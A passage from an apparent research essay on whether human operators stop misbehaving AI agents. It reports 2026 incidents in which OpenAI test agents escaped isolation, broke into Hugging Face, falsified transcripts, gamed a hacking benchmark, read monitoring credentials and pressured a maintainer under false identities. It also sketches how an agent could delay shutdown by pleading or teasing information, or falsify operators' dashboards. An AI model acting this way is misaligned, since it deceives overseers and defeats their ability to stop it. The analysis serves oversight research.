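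In that experiment, people hesitated longest, 14.4 seconds on average, when their robot had been businesslike until it pleaded. People whose robot had been chatty and personal took 6.2 seconds. The times in the businesslike group varied widely, so a few slow participants may account for much of the difference. Still, an agent that looks after servers is businesslike nearly all the time, so an engineer would probably find a sudden plea from it just as strange.

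An operator could find it easier or harder than these students did to switch a machine off. The students could be kind to the robot because leaving it on would do no harm. The engineer knows that customer records are leaving the building, and she uses a controller instead of pressing a button on something with a face. But she also has a good reason to wait, because stopping the agent may stop the payment system. The robots gave the students no such reason. A machine may make people uneasy even without pleading. *It was Tragic* (2025) reports that participants interpreted a robot's standard turn-off action in dramatically negative terms.

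### Keeping someone in the conversation

Current chatbots can delay people with words alone. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, and participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving |
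|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 16 seconds |
| A plea that it needs the user | 42 seconds |
| A complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds |
| A demand for an answer | 55 seconds |
| Words describing how it grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds |
| A remark that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds |

The plea, the closest equivalent to what the robots said, had the smallest effect on time. The promise of more information had the largest, and it worked through curiosity. Guilt explained none of the effects. De Freitas and colleagues also examined 250 conversations in which people had replied to one of the manipulative messages, and found that three-quarters of these people had repeated that they were leaving.

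An agent trying to delay recovery might therefore do better to tell the engineer that there is something she should know about the payment records. Eighty extra seconds could be enough to finish a transfer. The participants were only leaving a chat and had no reason to hurry, so the delay may be shorter for an engineer shutting down a system in response to an alarm. She can avoid the delay entirely by using the controller without telling the agent first. If a sound agent has something important to report, it can write it in a log for her to read after the agent has stopped.

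### Approving almost everything

Some operators accept whatever an agent proposes without argument. Psychologists call this automation bias, which means relying on an automated system's output without checking it enough. Őrsi and colleagues describe an experiment by Saunderson and Nejat in which people changed their answers in a memory and attention task because a robot suggested different ones. The robot was more persuasive when it acted as an equal than when it acted as a superior.

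Approving a coding assistant's actions resembles an operator's job. Anthropic's Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command.

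The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%). An automated classifier, which Anthropic wanted to use in place of the permission requests, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers to begin with.

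Anthropic ran the study itself and published it to support a change to its product, so an independent replication would be valuable. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a bad command could not destroy anything of their own. This probably made them less careful than they would be at work, although knowing that somebody was evaluating them may have made them more careful.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different work.

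Permission requests differ from most recovery decisions. Each request concerns a single command, and dozens or hundreds arrive each day, interrupting other work. An alarm about an agent should be rare and have the engineer's full attention. This difference shrinks if alarms are frequent and mostly false. The file-integrity checker that Chen and colleagues tested raised an alarm in about half of normal sessions, and an engineer who dismisses such alarms every day may soon treat them like permission requests.

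The closest match is the regular renewal of approval under recovery by default. A renewal that takes one click could easily become a habit. People also find ways to avoid repeated requests. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have turned off permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. An operator who finds a daily renewal tedious could write a script to do it, and the script would renew approval even if the agent were compromised.

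Users were much more critical when Claude Code showed them a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. This suggests that they read the plans, but it doesn't prove that people are better at spotting danger in them, because a user may reject a plan merely because she prefers another approach. A weekly renewal that requires the operator to review what the agent did might work better than a daily one that requires only a click, as long as the operator can still stop the agent at any time.

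### What a second reviewer adds

A second reviewer helps most if her mistakes are independent of the first one's. Anthropic's counts allow a rough test of this, with the classifier as the first reviewer and the human testers as the second. The testers caught 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, or 15%, but only 6 of the 116 that it missed, or 5%. Adding the testers to the classifier therefore raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116, raising the share to 90.5%.

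The classifier's blocks did not influence the testers, so the testers were not copying it. More likely, some dangerous commands look harmless to both people and software, which is a mild common-cause failure. The result could be different for two people, who may make more similar mistakes than a person and a program do. A reviewer who can see a colleague's approval also has another reason to agree.

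Suppose two people each reject 13.6% of dangerous commands, and either can block a command alone. If their errors are independent, together they stop about 25%. If one always follows the other, they stop no more than a single reviewer would. A rule requiring three objections from seven such reviewers would do worse still, stopping less than 6% of dangerous commands even if their errors were independent. Operators should do better than this when voting on recovery, which is a more serious task than approving commands, but the example shows why a *k*-of-*n* rule cannot make up for people who have stopped checking.

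A company could test whether two reviewers work independently by planting the same harmless test commands in front of both. If each misses 86.4% of the commands and they work independently, both should miss the same command about 75% of the time (0.864²). A higher figure would mean they tend to fail together. The company could then repeat the test with the first reviewer's decision hidden from the second. If hiding it lowers the share that both miss, the second reviewer had been following the first. If it makes no difference, the reviewers probably need different evidence, such as the text of the command for one and a network monitor for the other.

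### The experiment that would settle more

A direct test of the operator's role would use engineers who already do on-call work. The researchers would train them on a written trigger for starting recovery, such as an agent sending more than a set amount of data to an unapproved address. They would then simulate incidents without notice during ordinary shifts over several months, because people who expect an incident on a particular afternoon will watch for it. Some incidents would involve a compromised agent and others an uncompromised agent doing something similar, so that the researchers could count false recoveries as well as missed compromises.

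The experiment would mainly compare engineers who have no contact with the agent with engineers who can chat with it while they decide. In the simulation, the agent would try to keep running by making arguments about the payment system in some incidents and by pleading or promising information in others. Other groups of engineers could receive only short, slow messages from the agent, or a warning about these tactics beforehand. The researchers would record whether each engineer started recovery and how long she took, since a correct decision is of little use once the transfer has finished.

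Researchers could test the effect of a colleague in the same way. Some engineers would decide alone, some would have a colleague who sees their decision before giving an opinion, and some would have a colleague who must decide before seeing it.

If 70% of engineers who have had no contact start recovery, and chatting lowers this to 50%, a study would need about 93 engineers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Many companies employ fewer on-call staff than that, so several companies would probably have to run the study together.

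## What incidents with deployed and internal AI systems show about human response

Until someone runs such an experiment, the closest substitute is the record of real incidents in which people did or did not stop an AI system that was causing harm. These incidents have no control group, and much of what outsiders know about them comes from the companies involved. None of the main incidents of 2026 tested unalterable recovery hardware, so they are evidence only about the people who would have to use it.

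### How often anyone stopped a harmful system

Perez studied about 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms involving AI. The study divides a stop into four components. Technical affordances are the available means of interruption, including what someone can stop, how quickly and with what side effects. Interruption authority is the power to use those means, including over someone's objection. Epistemic triggers are the evidence that justifies a stop. Epistemic standing concerns whose knowledge counts when people start, confirm or dispute a stop.

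By June 2026, Anthropic had released its Claude Fable 5 model to the public and given Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of organizations. On June 12, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals because somebody had demonstrated a way around the safeguards. Anthropic could cut off access but could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

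The technical affordance therefore existed, though it was blunt. The other three components were in dispute. Anthropic argued that the problem was narrow and already known, and the two sides disagreed about who should make the final decision about the model's safety. Worldwide access to Fable 5 returned on July 1, after Anthropic trained a classifier to block the demonstrated method. An unalterable recovery mechanism would supply only the technical affordance, the first of the four components.

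Perez had two language models from different laboratories code the incidents independently, under a protocol fixed in advance. Perez kept 1,213 incidents for analysis and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. That figure is not the share of cases in which a stop was unavailable, because some harms, such as a faked video that has already spread, leave nothing to interrupt.

Where a stop was possible but nobody made one, the coding recorded what was missing. For informational, economic and societal harms, such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, it was mostly legal authority, because nobody had a clear right to use the practical means of intervening. For physical harms and agentic systems, it was mostly the technical capacity to stop.

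The record of incidents with AI agents supports building better mechanisms, but it does not show that people would use them well. A case coded as lacking the technical means is little evidence of what its operators would have done with them.

Perez also found that stops became more likely as systems became more autonomous, possibly because an autonomous system often runs long enough for somebody to interrupt it, whereas a chatbot has finished its bad answer by the time the user reads it. Autonomous systems also cause different kinds of harm, so the pattern doesn't show that they are easier to stop.

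Using two models as coders guards against the quirks of either one, but less well against errors they share. If an entry omits that an engineer quietly switched the system off, both models will probably record that nobody stopped it. Their agreement would not reveal this common-cause failure.

The database itself may be a larger source of bias. Suppose an incident that somebody stops is only a quarter as likely to enter the database as one that nobody stops, because it does less damage and gets less news coverage. A database split of 80% unstopped and 20% stopped would then correspond to an even split in reality, since 20 ÷ 0.25 = 80. The bias could also run the other way, because harms that nobody notices are never stopped and never enter the database. The 80% figure describes harms that became public and should not be read as the rate at which operators fail.

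### The break-in at Hugging Face

The record is much fuller for an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from each other and from the internet. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do.

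OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, gives dates for the main events. On the same day, three outside investigators from the research organizations METR and Redwood Research published their own account of the agents' behaviour (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, so the dates of the human decisions come mainly from OpenAI's account.

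| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event | Human stage |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Agents post the first message on an improvised board | None yet |
| About May 26 | An internal team sees board activity and forbidden internet access | Noticing |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop | Noticing, interpreting and deciding |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders find a compromised internal service and take it offline | Partial containment |
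| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | Restart |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then locks them out | Containment by the victim |
| July 19, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises another alert | Noticing |
| July 19, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs | Containment |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and blocks the test | Attribution and containment |
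| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved and its derivatives | Wider containment |

### The alert two weeks before the attack

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. A better detector would address only the first failure.

On June 27, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began, the detector worked. The responders understood much of what they saw, since they traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and recognized that agents were using an internal service as a message board. The response failed at the decision stage, when they advised that stopping the run was not required.

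OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. Tracing the activity to a hacking test may have reassured the staff, because hacking looks normal in such a test. The engineer in the invented Friday-night case faced a similar ambiguity. OpenAI now accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It doesn't say how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless, so outsiders can't judge how unreasonable the advice was at the time.

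The first real intervention came after an outage. Heavy use by the agents made the internal service unavailable late on July 4. The next day, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, kept a copy of its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials.

At that point, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The on-call responders had identified it eight days earlier. In Perez's terms, the company had evidence for a broader stop, but the people with authority to order one made their decision without it.

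### A restart that left the agents unchanged

OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the old message board, and fixed the weaknesses it had found. It let the hacking tests resume on July 7. The agent records that Wijk and colleagues examined begin around 21:00 that evening. Shortly after midnight, agents were reaching the internet again, and by the following afternoon they had a new message board.

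OpenAI restored the service to a known good state but did not restore the agents. The research model behind most of the attack had gone through part of its training while the earlier board and internet access were available. OpenAI later found that training had reinforced the model's habit of communicating through improvised channels. Restoring the service's storage did not change the model, so it could not remove that habit.

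The tasks also had not changed. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents that could not succeed honestly kept looking for ways to cheat. This resembled the cycle of attack and recovery that Regenscheid warns of in firmware.

OpenAI restarted with tens of thousands of agents at once, according to Wijk and colleagues. A more cautious restart would have begun with a few agents and someone watching them. If a small trial had reproduced the message board within a day, as the full run did, the operators could have learned about the problem before the agents reached anyone else's systems.

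### Who stopped the attack and who recognized it

Hugging Face, the victim of the break-in, was the first to contain it. Perez notes that the company detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Its staff could lock the agents out of Hugging Face's systems but could not shut down the agents, which kept running at OpenAI for another six days. This is a small example of Perez's point that stopping an AI agent in one place may not stop its activity elsewhere.

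Much of the attack had already subsided before Hugging Face acted. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an external process probably killed them, but do not know what it was. OpenAI's timeline records no decision to stop them. The largest interruption of the attack may therefore have been an accident, so it should not be counted as evidence that the operators were in control.

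Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. Nobody at OpenAI had yet connected the intruder with the company's own tests.

The July 19 alert came from separate actions in which agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. While investigating it, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. Its investigators had also independently found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server, which gave both companies good reason to think they were investigating the same incident.

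The break-in was thus traced to its source nine days after it began, partly by luck. If the agents had left OpenAI's infrastructure alone, there might have been no alert on July 19. Hugging Face already had a server name that pointed to OpenAI, so it might have worked out the source eventually, but the agents would have had more time.

Even after the alert, more than five and a half hours passed before responders began stopping runs. OpenAI doesn't say how much of that time went on interpreting the alert and how much on deciding what to do. Meanwhile, the agents extended their control within OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had issued the alert. There is no sign that they used these credentials to silence the tool, but a slower response would have given them more opportunity to do so.

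Finding every copy took longer still. OpenAI's staff reported on July 23 that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind most of the attack. On July 29, they found another version of the model and shut it down too. An operator with a power switch that always worked would still have had to find out which machines to switch off.

### What the agents hid, and from whom

Operators may respond late because an agent hid the evidence or because they didn't look for it, and these causes call for different remedies. One way to tell them apart is to check what the operators' records contained at the time. If the evidence was there and intact, the operators failed to find it or act on it. If an agent had altered or removed it, concealment at least contributed to the delay.

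By this test, people caused most of the delays before the Hugging Face attack. An internal team saw some of the activity in May, and responders found the message board in June. The messages were stored in a service that OpenAI ran. Agents often wrote in their reasoning, which OpenAI could read, that they were doing something outside their task.

Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions and found that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. The cases the investigators noticed were small experiments and easy to recognize, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to find.

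The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer that they believed would read their transcripts and reject any solution obtained by cheating. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, agents gave this scorer as the reason for their tampering, never human readers. As far as the investigators could establish, OpenAI had not set up such a check. The agents' situational awareness was therefore poor in one important respect, and this shaped what they hid. They took little interest in disguising their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it. Their reasoning therefore gave human investigators unusually candid evidence, which might not be available in future incidents if agents learn that people read their reasoning.

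The two reports differ on how much the tampering achieved. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements can be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different record. Even so, a person who read only those transcripts would have seen false entries.

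At least one deception could have misled a person. An agent submitted a malicious change to a private software repository at Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The change never reached production, and OpenAI does not say who closed the proposal.

The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they used AI agents to analyse it, mostly running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agent that summarized this episode did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive, and a second agent suggested that the first might have overstated the concern. Wijk and colleagues found no specific evidence that either agent had misled them on purpose, but they could not rule out deception in the analysis generally.

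Operators deciding whether to restart an agent may be in the same position. If they rely on a summary written by a model of the same kind, that model may share the agent's blind spots. They could reduce this risk by using a model from another developer and having people read a random sample of the original records.

The investigators found almost no attempts by the agents to influence people. In one case, an agent considered emailing a researcher to request access to a dataset, recognized that this could be a form of social engineering, and asked the other agents to consent or veto. Ethical objections stopped the plan. Operators should not count on this restraint, because many of the same agents took part in the break-in despite knowing that it was outside their task.

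The investigators also did not report agents speeding up the attack because they expected operators to stop them. Agents did prepare for their own runs to end. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a newcomer with more time left, and others left scripts that would report back after they had finished. They did this because their budgets were limited, but it would also have made recovery harder, since stopping one agent would have left its work available to hundreds of others.

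The incident therefore gives a baseline for how operators respond to agents that make little effort to deceive them. There is no reason to expect operators to do better against agents that try harder to deceive them.

### The new rule for on-call staff

OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If staff cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to stop tests automatically if nobody answers the page.

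This is a partial step toward recovery by default. On June 27, the run continued because responders saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, tracing the activity to a known test would not be enough to let it continue, because an innocent-sounding explanation does not make a real alert false. If OpenAI finishes implementing automatic termination, an agent will no longer keep running because an engineer is asleep or absent.

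If staff met both targets, a pause would follow within about an hour. On July 19, responders needed more than five times as long. A pause that quick could have made a great difference on July 11, when the agents first extracted internal data from a Hugging Face machine at 04:38 and first ran their own commands there at 16:07.

OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI was judging its own system and already knew what to look for. A page also does not ensure that people intervene. The June alert reached people promptly enough, but they let the run continue.

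How well the rule works will depend on how many alerts are false. If most are, staff may start using the 30 minutes to look for a reason to dismiss the alert, much as Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands after a long run of harmless ones. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for the monitor. An organization adopting a similar rule should record how often staff dismiss alerts and have someone else recheck a sample of the dismissals.

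### Late discovery and a direct attempt at influence

The break-in at Hugging Face became public within days because the company noticed it. Agents run by OpenAI also accessed a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, in June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the government in September.

Only the month of each stage is known, but discovery took at least a month and could have taken nearly three. No switch could have helped during that time because nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to stop. Reporting then added a separate delay. The owners of an affected system may need to change passwords or check for damage, and they can't start until somebody tells them.

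More such cases have come to light since July. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity and has informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. A notice does not necessarily mean that a break-in succeeded. Given the number of notices, though, routine monitoring appears to have missed a good deal that the later review found.

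The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, observed agents in some test runs using false identities to pressure the maintainer of a software project, who refused. This kind of influence was nearly absent from the Hugging Face incident.

One maintainer's refusal is encouraging but weak evidence about operators. A maintainer under pressure can usually keep things safe by doing nothing, because the request can't take effect without their agreement, whereas an operator who does nothing leaves the agent running. The maintainer's position is closer to that of someone asked to approve a restart, or to renew approval under recovery by default.

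False identities like these could undermine multi-party authorization. If operators discuss a decision by text, an agent posing as several people could make it look as if most of the group had already agreed to wait. A *k*-of-*n* rule enforced with separate keys would stop the agent from casting the operators' votes, but not from influencing them with a fake majority. Operators would do better to confirm each other's views by phone or in person.

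### Two pauses in training

OpenAI also stopped work on a larger scale. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on August 18 that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. By September, OpenAI was running its most capable models again, and one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training a second time.

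The second pause lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and internal use of its frontier models on October 1. The pause therefore began around September 20.

OpenAI prepared this restart differently from the one in July, when the tests resumed two days after responders opened a security incident, once the responders had dealt with the weaknesses they knew about. In September, OpenAI set teams of agents to look for ways out of the restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including ways to reach the internet and to communicate across barriers, and OpenAI repaired these before training resumed. This kind of test checks whether the agents can repeat the behaviour, which the July repairs did not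 show.

The standard OpenAI describes is modest, however. OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors, but routes that take more effort may remain. The company also chose the test, judged the result and decided when to restart, while every day of delay held up its most important work.

On October 22, the outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, found during a pilot review earlier in 2026. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times. The finding does not show that any agent did so. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

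The pauses show that a company can interrupt valuable work when its leaders accept that something is wrong. They are less informative about an engineer who has to stop a single agent at night. OpenAI's leaders acted after people had recognized an incident, and they had days to decide how to proceed. The engineer has to act while she is still unsure whether there is an incident, and the response on June 27 failed at that stage.

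## Accidents and attacks in other fields where the safeguard waited on people

OpenAI gives no reason for letting its agents' run continue on June 27. After some older accidents, investigators could question the people in the room, so we know who hesitated, what they had in front of them and whether a quicker decision would have helped. None of these cases involved an AI agent, but all of the safeguards depended on people. They include a drilling rig's disconnect button, a rule requiring several people to sign, a key switch on a safety controller and cryptographic keys divided among several holders.

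### A disconnect button and two commanders

The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon had an emergency disconnect that could cut the drill pipe, seal the well on the sea floor and release the rig so that it could move away. A person had to start it, but two other systems could seal the well automatically, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Deepwater Horizon RBS 8D BOP MUX Control System Report* (2014). On April 20, 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well exploded on the rig. Eleven people died, and the well leaked into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days.

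The longest human delay came before anyone thought of disconnecting. According to BSEE, the US offshore safety regulator, the crew first saw abnormal pressure in the drill pipe at about 5:52 p.m. They tried three times to release it, then settled on a harmless explanation, the "bladder effect". They did not realize that the well was flowing until mud came out on the rig floor at about 9:41. OpenAI's responders similarly saw a warning sign in June and found a reason not to worry about it.

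The assistant driller phoned a superior at about 9:45 to say the well was blowing out. Gas alarms started on the bridge at about 9:48, and the first explosion followed within roughly a minute. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) puts the call and the alarms at about 9:50, but on either timeline the crew had less than ten minutes after the mud appeared before the explosion.

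Transocean, which operated the rig, had assigned the disconnect to the driller. BSEE found no evidence that he or anyone else tried to start it from the panel on the drill floor, and the first explosions probably killed the people working there. Under Transocean's emergency manual, the master, the rig's captain, had no defined role in disconnecting. People on the bridge had to make the decision with little guidance.

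The subsea supervisor, who looked after the equipment on the sea floor, came to the bridge and said he was disconnecting. The master answered, "No, calm down." A BP representative at the panel said that the crew had closed the well, then changed his mind and told the supervisor to press the button, which the supervisor did. About five minutes later the offshore installation manager arrived, and the master asked him for permission to disconnect.

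The master asked because the rig had two commanders. The installation manager was in charge while the rig was attached to a well, and the master was supposed to take over in an emergency, but nobody announced the change. The rig had this arrangement only because its flag state, the Marshall Islands, had misclassified it through a clerical error. The operations manual gave the master overriding authority in matters of safety, but the U.S. Coast Guard found that he did not know this covered the disconnect.

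### What a faster decision would have changed

The request for permission, the most quoted part of the story, probably made no difference. The supervisor had already pressed the button, and nothing had happened. The panel appeared to go through a normal sequence, but the command never left it because the system had no hydraulic power. In 2011, the chief counsel's team of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling suggested that the explosions had damaged the connections to the sea floor, which would mean the button was already useless when the argument on the bridge began.

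If the crew had pressed the disconnect button before the explosions, the signal might have reached the equipment, but it is less certain that this would have sealed the well. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Board Approves Final Report Finding Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failed* (2014) concludes that the blades meant to cut the pipe and seal the well probably closed that night, but that the pipe had buckled out of position, so the blades punctured it instead of cutting it cleanly. The pipe probably buckled within the first minutes, when the crew closed other valves around it to contain the flow. On this account, the disconnect could have sealed the well only if somebody had used it before closing those valves. Pressing the button after the pipe buckled but before the explosions might still have let the rig move away from the well. BSEE calls the late attempt to disconnect only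 a possible contributing cause of the failed response.

An organization that plans to pause a suspect agent before restoring its system could run into the same problem. For example, the pause might leave files locked that the restore has to overwrite. The organization can find out only by testing the two steps in the order people would use them.

Crews regularly tested the parts of the sea-floor equipment they needed for daily drilling, but according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, neither BP nor Transocean regularly tested its emergency systems for hidden faults. Both of its redundant control units had faults. In one, a wiring fault had drained a battery and disabled the unit. The other had a different wiring fault and a different battery failure, which happened to cancel each other out. In the earlier calculation of a recovery chain, the reliability of the switch was known and close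 to 1, but nobody knew how reliable the emergency systems on this rig were.

People had also weakened some of the automatic safeguards. The crew had set certain gas detectors to report to the control panel without sounding an alarm, because false alarms woke sleeping people. They had bypassed a system that would have cut power to a control panel if gas could reach it, and a colleague told the chief electrician that the system had been off for five years. The Claude Code users who turned off permission checks did much the same.

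A bridge officer who saw the gas alarms could have shut down the engines, which might have prevented or delayed an explosion in the engine rooms. Nobody had trained her to do so, and it was risky because the engines powered the thrusters that held the rig over the well. Without them, the rig could have drifted and damaged its connection to the well. The engineer in the Friday-night example faces a similar problem because the agent she suspects also runs the payment system.

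The Coast Guard's investigators recommended rules that clearly designate one person in charge in both normal operation and emergencies. They also wanted guidance on which shutdowns should follow a gas alarm automatically. Four years after the accident, the Chemical Safety Board acknowledged that regulation had improved but warned that a similar accident could still occur. A company running an AI agent can easily adopt the first recommendation by writing down who may order a stop and making sure that person knows it.

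### Operators who saw nothing wrong

Unlike the people on Deepwater Horizon's bridge, the operators of an Iranian uranium enrichment plant did not know they had an emergency when Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, damaged their centrifuges. They could have stopped the machines, but their screens showed normal readings, so they saw no reason to. Clear authority and a reliable switch would not have helped them without evidence from another source, such as a separate instrument on the machines.

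The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit shows that multi-party authorization can fail when the signers see false information. Bybit kept a large reserve in a wallet that could release money only if several people signed. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) puts the minimum at three signers. On February 21, 2025, employees opened the signing page to approve a routine transfer. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, the page showed a legitimate transaction with the right destination, and they signed. Their signatures gave the attackers control of the wallet, and the attackers emptied it. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* puts the loss at $1.46 billion.

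CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that the attackers obtained three valid signatures. They did not need to steal a signer's key, forge a signature or bribe anyone. This is a common-cause failure, because one false page misled everybody who relied on it. A fourth signer reading the same page would probably have signed too.

The false page came from the company that supplied Bybit's wallet software. DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds* quotes the security firm Sygnia, which traced the attack to that company and found no intrusion at Bybit. Even a thorough inspection of Bybit's machines would therefore have found nothing. To avoid notice, the attackers altered the page only for Bybit's wallets, so the supplier's other customers saw nothing odd, and they worked during the normal hours of the developer whose access they were using.

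An AI agent that helps run a company's monitoring could take the same precautions. It could falsify only the charts read by the people responsible for stopping it. If an operator then asked another team whether the dashboard was working, that team would see accurate charts and honestly say yes, which would mislead the operator.

At Bybit, the signers' devices offered a second source of evidence. According to the chief executive's account, relayed by CertiK, they received the true transaction while the page displayed a different one. If each device had displayed the true transaction in terms the signer could compare with the transfer she intended, the deception would have been much harder. People who authorize an agent's restart could use a similar check. One could read the identity of the backup from the storage controller while another confirms on a separate network monitor that no copy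 of the agent is still running. A delay between approval and execution would help only if somebody used the time to look at such evidence.

Bybit's signers had to act for the harm to happen, as do people who approve a restart. A recovery trigger fails when nobody acts, which may be easier to arrange. The thieves had to produce one convincing false transaction at the right moment, whereas an agent that wants to go unnoticed only has to keep operators from seeing anything unusual that night.

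### A key left in the wrong position

The safeguard in the 2017 Triton attack was a physical switch. Oil refineries use safety controllers, separate computers that bring a process to a safe state when it becomes dangerous. CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors*, a US government account, attributes the attack, on a refinery in the Middle East, to Russian attackers who used malware built for one make of these controllers.

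Each controller had a key switch that engineers had to turn from "run" to "program" before they could reprogram it. ICS-CERT's security advisory *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* states that the software could deliver its payload only if the switch was set to "program". Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported* relays an allegation that the plant had left the switch in that position.

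Of all these cases, this is the closest to an unalterable recovery mechanism that fails because of people. The attackers' software could not turn a key, so it could not reach the controller as long as someone kept the switch on "run". The attackers did not have to deceive or rush the staff. Dragos' *Value of PLC Key Switch Monitoring to Keep Critical Systems More Secure* explains that, apart from the engineers who maintained such controllers, most plant staff knew or thought little about the switch's position. The operators depended on this protection but did not handle the key and had no particular reason to check the switch. The safety system detected a mistake the attackers had made, but more careful attackers might have given it nothing to detect.

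Afterwards, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised plants to display an alarm at operators' stations whenever the switch is in "program" mode, and to remove and secure the key. Both measures suit AI systems, which have similar switches. A technician may remove a write-protection jumper to install new firmware, or make the backup storage writable during a move to new hardware, and forget to undo the change. The alarm should come from equipment the agent cannot influence.

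Brief lapses in protection matter more when the threat is an agent than when it is an accident. Suppose a protection is off for one week a year, or about 2% of the time. A fault that happens at random will usually miss that week. An agent that can tell when the protection is off can wait for that week, and unlike an outside attacker, it is already on the machine. A switch that turns the protection back on automatically after an hour would be safer than one that relies on the technician's memory, even with an alarm.

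### One lost key out of three

Removing and securing a key creates the opposite risk, that nobody can produce it when it is needed. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a society for people who study codes and ciphers, scheduled its 2025 election of three directors and four officers for October 13 to November 14. Members voted through Helios, an electronic system that encrypts ballots to keep them secret. Three trustees each held part of the key, and the system could reveal the result only if all three contributed.

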